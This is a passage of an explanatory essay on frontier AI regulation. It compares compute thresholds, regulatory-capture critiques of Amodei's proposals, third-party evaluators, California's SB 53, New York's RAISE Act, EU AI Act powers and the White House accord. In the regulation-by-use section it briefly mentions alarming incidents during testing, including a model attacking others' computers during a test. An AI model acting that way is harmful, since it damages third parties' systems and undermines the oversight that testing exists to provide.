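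### Would the rules protect the companies that proposed them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell one family of models, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

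Fixed compliance costs favour large firms. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half its revenue. Investors might never fund the start-up, and the large company would have one less competitor.

Amodei answers that the law should apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. If the start-up is exempt, it pays nothing and gains an advantage over Anthropic. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how a law defines the frontier. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article, includes the allegation that Anthropic has circulated a sample federal bill in Congress that would set the threshold for coverage at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, and the article puts today's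 frontier models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times the bill's reported threshold.

A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The model would fall under the reported bill but below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company well behind the leaders could build such a model.

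If the report is accurate and the bill has no other threshold, the criticism is a good one, because the bill would apply to far more developers than Amodei's essay suggests. But a bill can combine a low threshold for models with a high one for companies, as California's law does with computing power and revenue, and it's unclear from the criticism whether Anthropic's draft did so. The European Union also uses 10²⁵, so Anthropic didn't invent the number.

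There is also a safety argument for a lower threshold. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 may do things that required far more a few years earlier. AI safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. Legislators can answer Sacks's objection by exempting small developers, but that would leave some of these dangers unregulated, and including small developers would support his objection.

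Other critics are more worried about the people who would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hot Air alleges that the available outside evaluators have close financial and personal links to Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* makes a milder version of the point, referring to METR's "monopoly on trust". If only one organisation has the expertise and reputation to inspect every company, its mistakes and loyalties matter a great deal.

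These are reasons to design the rules carefully. A government could license several evaluators, pay them from a levy on the industry so that no company chose its own inspector, and let companies appeal to a court. Fist and colleagues would reject any new regulatory system that was likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Amodei's proposal would allow government employees to serve as evaluators and would require a defined administrative process for blocking models.

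A rule can benefit its sponsor and still be good. Hygiene inspections help a restaurant with a clean kitchen, but they also help its customers. Anthropic's interest in the outcome, which increased when it listed its shares on 19 November, is a good reason for someone else to write the thresholds, but it doesn't show that a model should help build its successor without a wait.

Competition with China raises a harder problem. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each new American model were delayed 90 days and Chinese models weren't, two generations could use up a six-month lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American advances. Amodei would also combine the rules with tighter export controls on chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the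 Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and that the Chinese response was to call it a "Cold War playbook".

Some legislators think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would be closer to refusing to gather power than Amodei's waiting period, which would let companies gather it more slowly. But a ban has the same definition problem as the thresholds, because someone would have to recognise such an AI before anyone finished building it.

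### What governments require

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press) and *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (Forbes) describe commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Breaking the accord is not an offence. The accord's main value is that six competitors made the same promises at once, which slightly reduces each one's fear of acting alone.

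California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

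SB 53 therefore makes a company's promises enforceable without dictating most of what it must promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law alongside its main safety policy, and worries that companies could submit one document for the law and follow another "for real". A separate document may be clearer about legal duties, but it also lets a company put its more ambitious promises in a policy that the attorney general can't enforce.

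New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. Companies prefer one national rule to several state ones, but Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. He also opposes using a federal law to weaken existing liability for harm.

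The European Union has stronger powers under the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, require changes to a model and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

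For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum California penalty for one violation. A company might treat the California penalty as a business expense. Europe's powers are less certain before a model is released, because the Act generally exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market. This gap is serious because the past year's most alarming incidents happened during tests.

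### Regulating uses, models or companies

These laws assign responsibility to different parties, depending on whether they regulate how people use AI, particular models or the companies that build them.

When a hospital uses an AI model to suggest doses of medicine, regulation by use places duties on the hospital and the firm that sells the dosing tool, because they know the patients and the purpose. The EU takes this approach to what it calls high-risk uses. It works well for ordinary harms, since the same model may be harmless when it writes advertisements. But it does little when a model attacks somebody else's computers during a test, before anyone has put it to use.

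Regulation by model places duties on whoever trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power. It can require tests before anyone knows how customers will use the model, and customers such as hospitals don't have to judge dangers they can't see. But computing power is only a rough guide to capability, so a developer just below the threshold may have a more dangerous model than one just above it. The amount of computing power also doesn't show whether a company protects its models from theft.

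Regulation by company covers all of a developer's conduct, including security, internal use of unreleased models and the automation of research. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under their proposal, a developer's duties would depend on characteristics such as how much it spends on AI research. Embedded evaluators suit this approach well because they watch an organisation over time. However, the approach could miss a small company with one very dangerous model, and years of close contact between a few large companies and their regulator would make regulatory capture more likely.

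For frontier research, regulating companies fills the most important gap, because the work that worries Amodei and the July signatories happens before any product exists. It works best alongside rules for models, which would apply to the small developer, and rules for uses, which would protect the hospital's patients. Victims would still need liability law to claim compensation.

### Instruments and definitions

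The table is one reading of how far each instrument puts the definitions into practice. It lists the two versions of refusing power separately, and "partly" means that an instrument puts a definition into practice in a limited or indirect way.

| Instrument | Downstream effects | Resource allocation | Stakeholder engagement | Not yielding to power | Not gathering power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
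| Frontier safety frameworks | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Pauses and shelved releases | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| July employees' statement | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Amodei's proposals | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| White House accord | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
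| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |

Every instrument addresses downstream effects and concentrates on preventing harm. The resource-allocation definition gets the least attention. Anthropic moved staff to safety work, and Amodei would exempt such work from the waiting period, but no instrument requires a company to show that a larger model is a better use of its talent and computing power than something else. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues proposed reserving a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use, but these laws contain no similar requirement.

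Stakeholder engagement mostly means letting people read reports. Californians can find out what a company has promised, which helps them object, but SB 53 gives them no part in deciding whether the company should train its next model.

SB 53 supports refusal to yield by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks. Nothing in the table protects a company that refuses a government's demands, and Anthropic had to defend its refusal in court. Pauses, capability limits and waiting periods would make companies gather power more slowly, but none limits how much of the world's AI a single company may eventually control.
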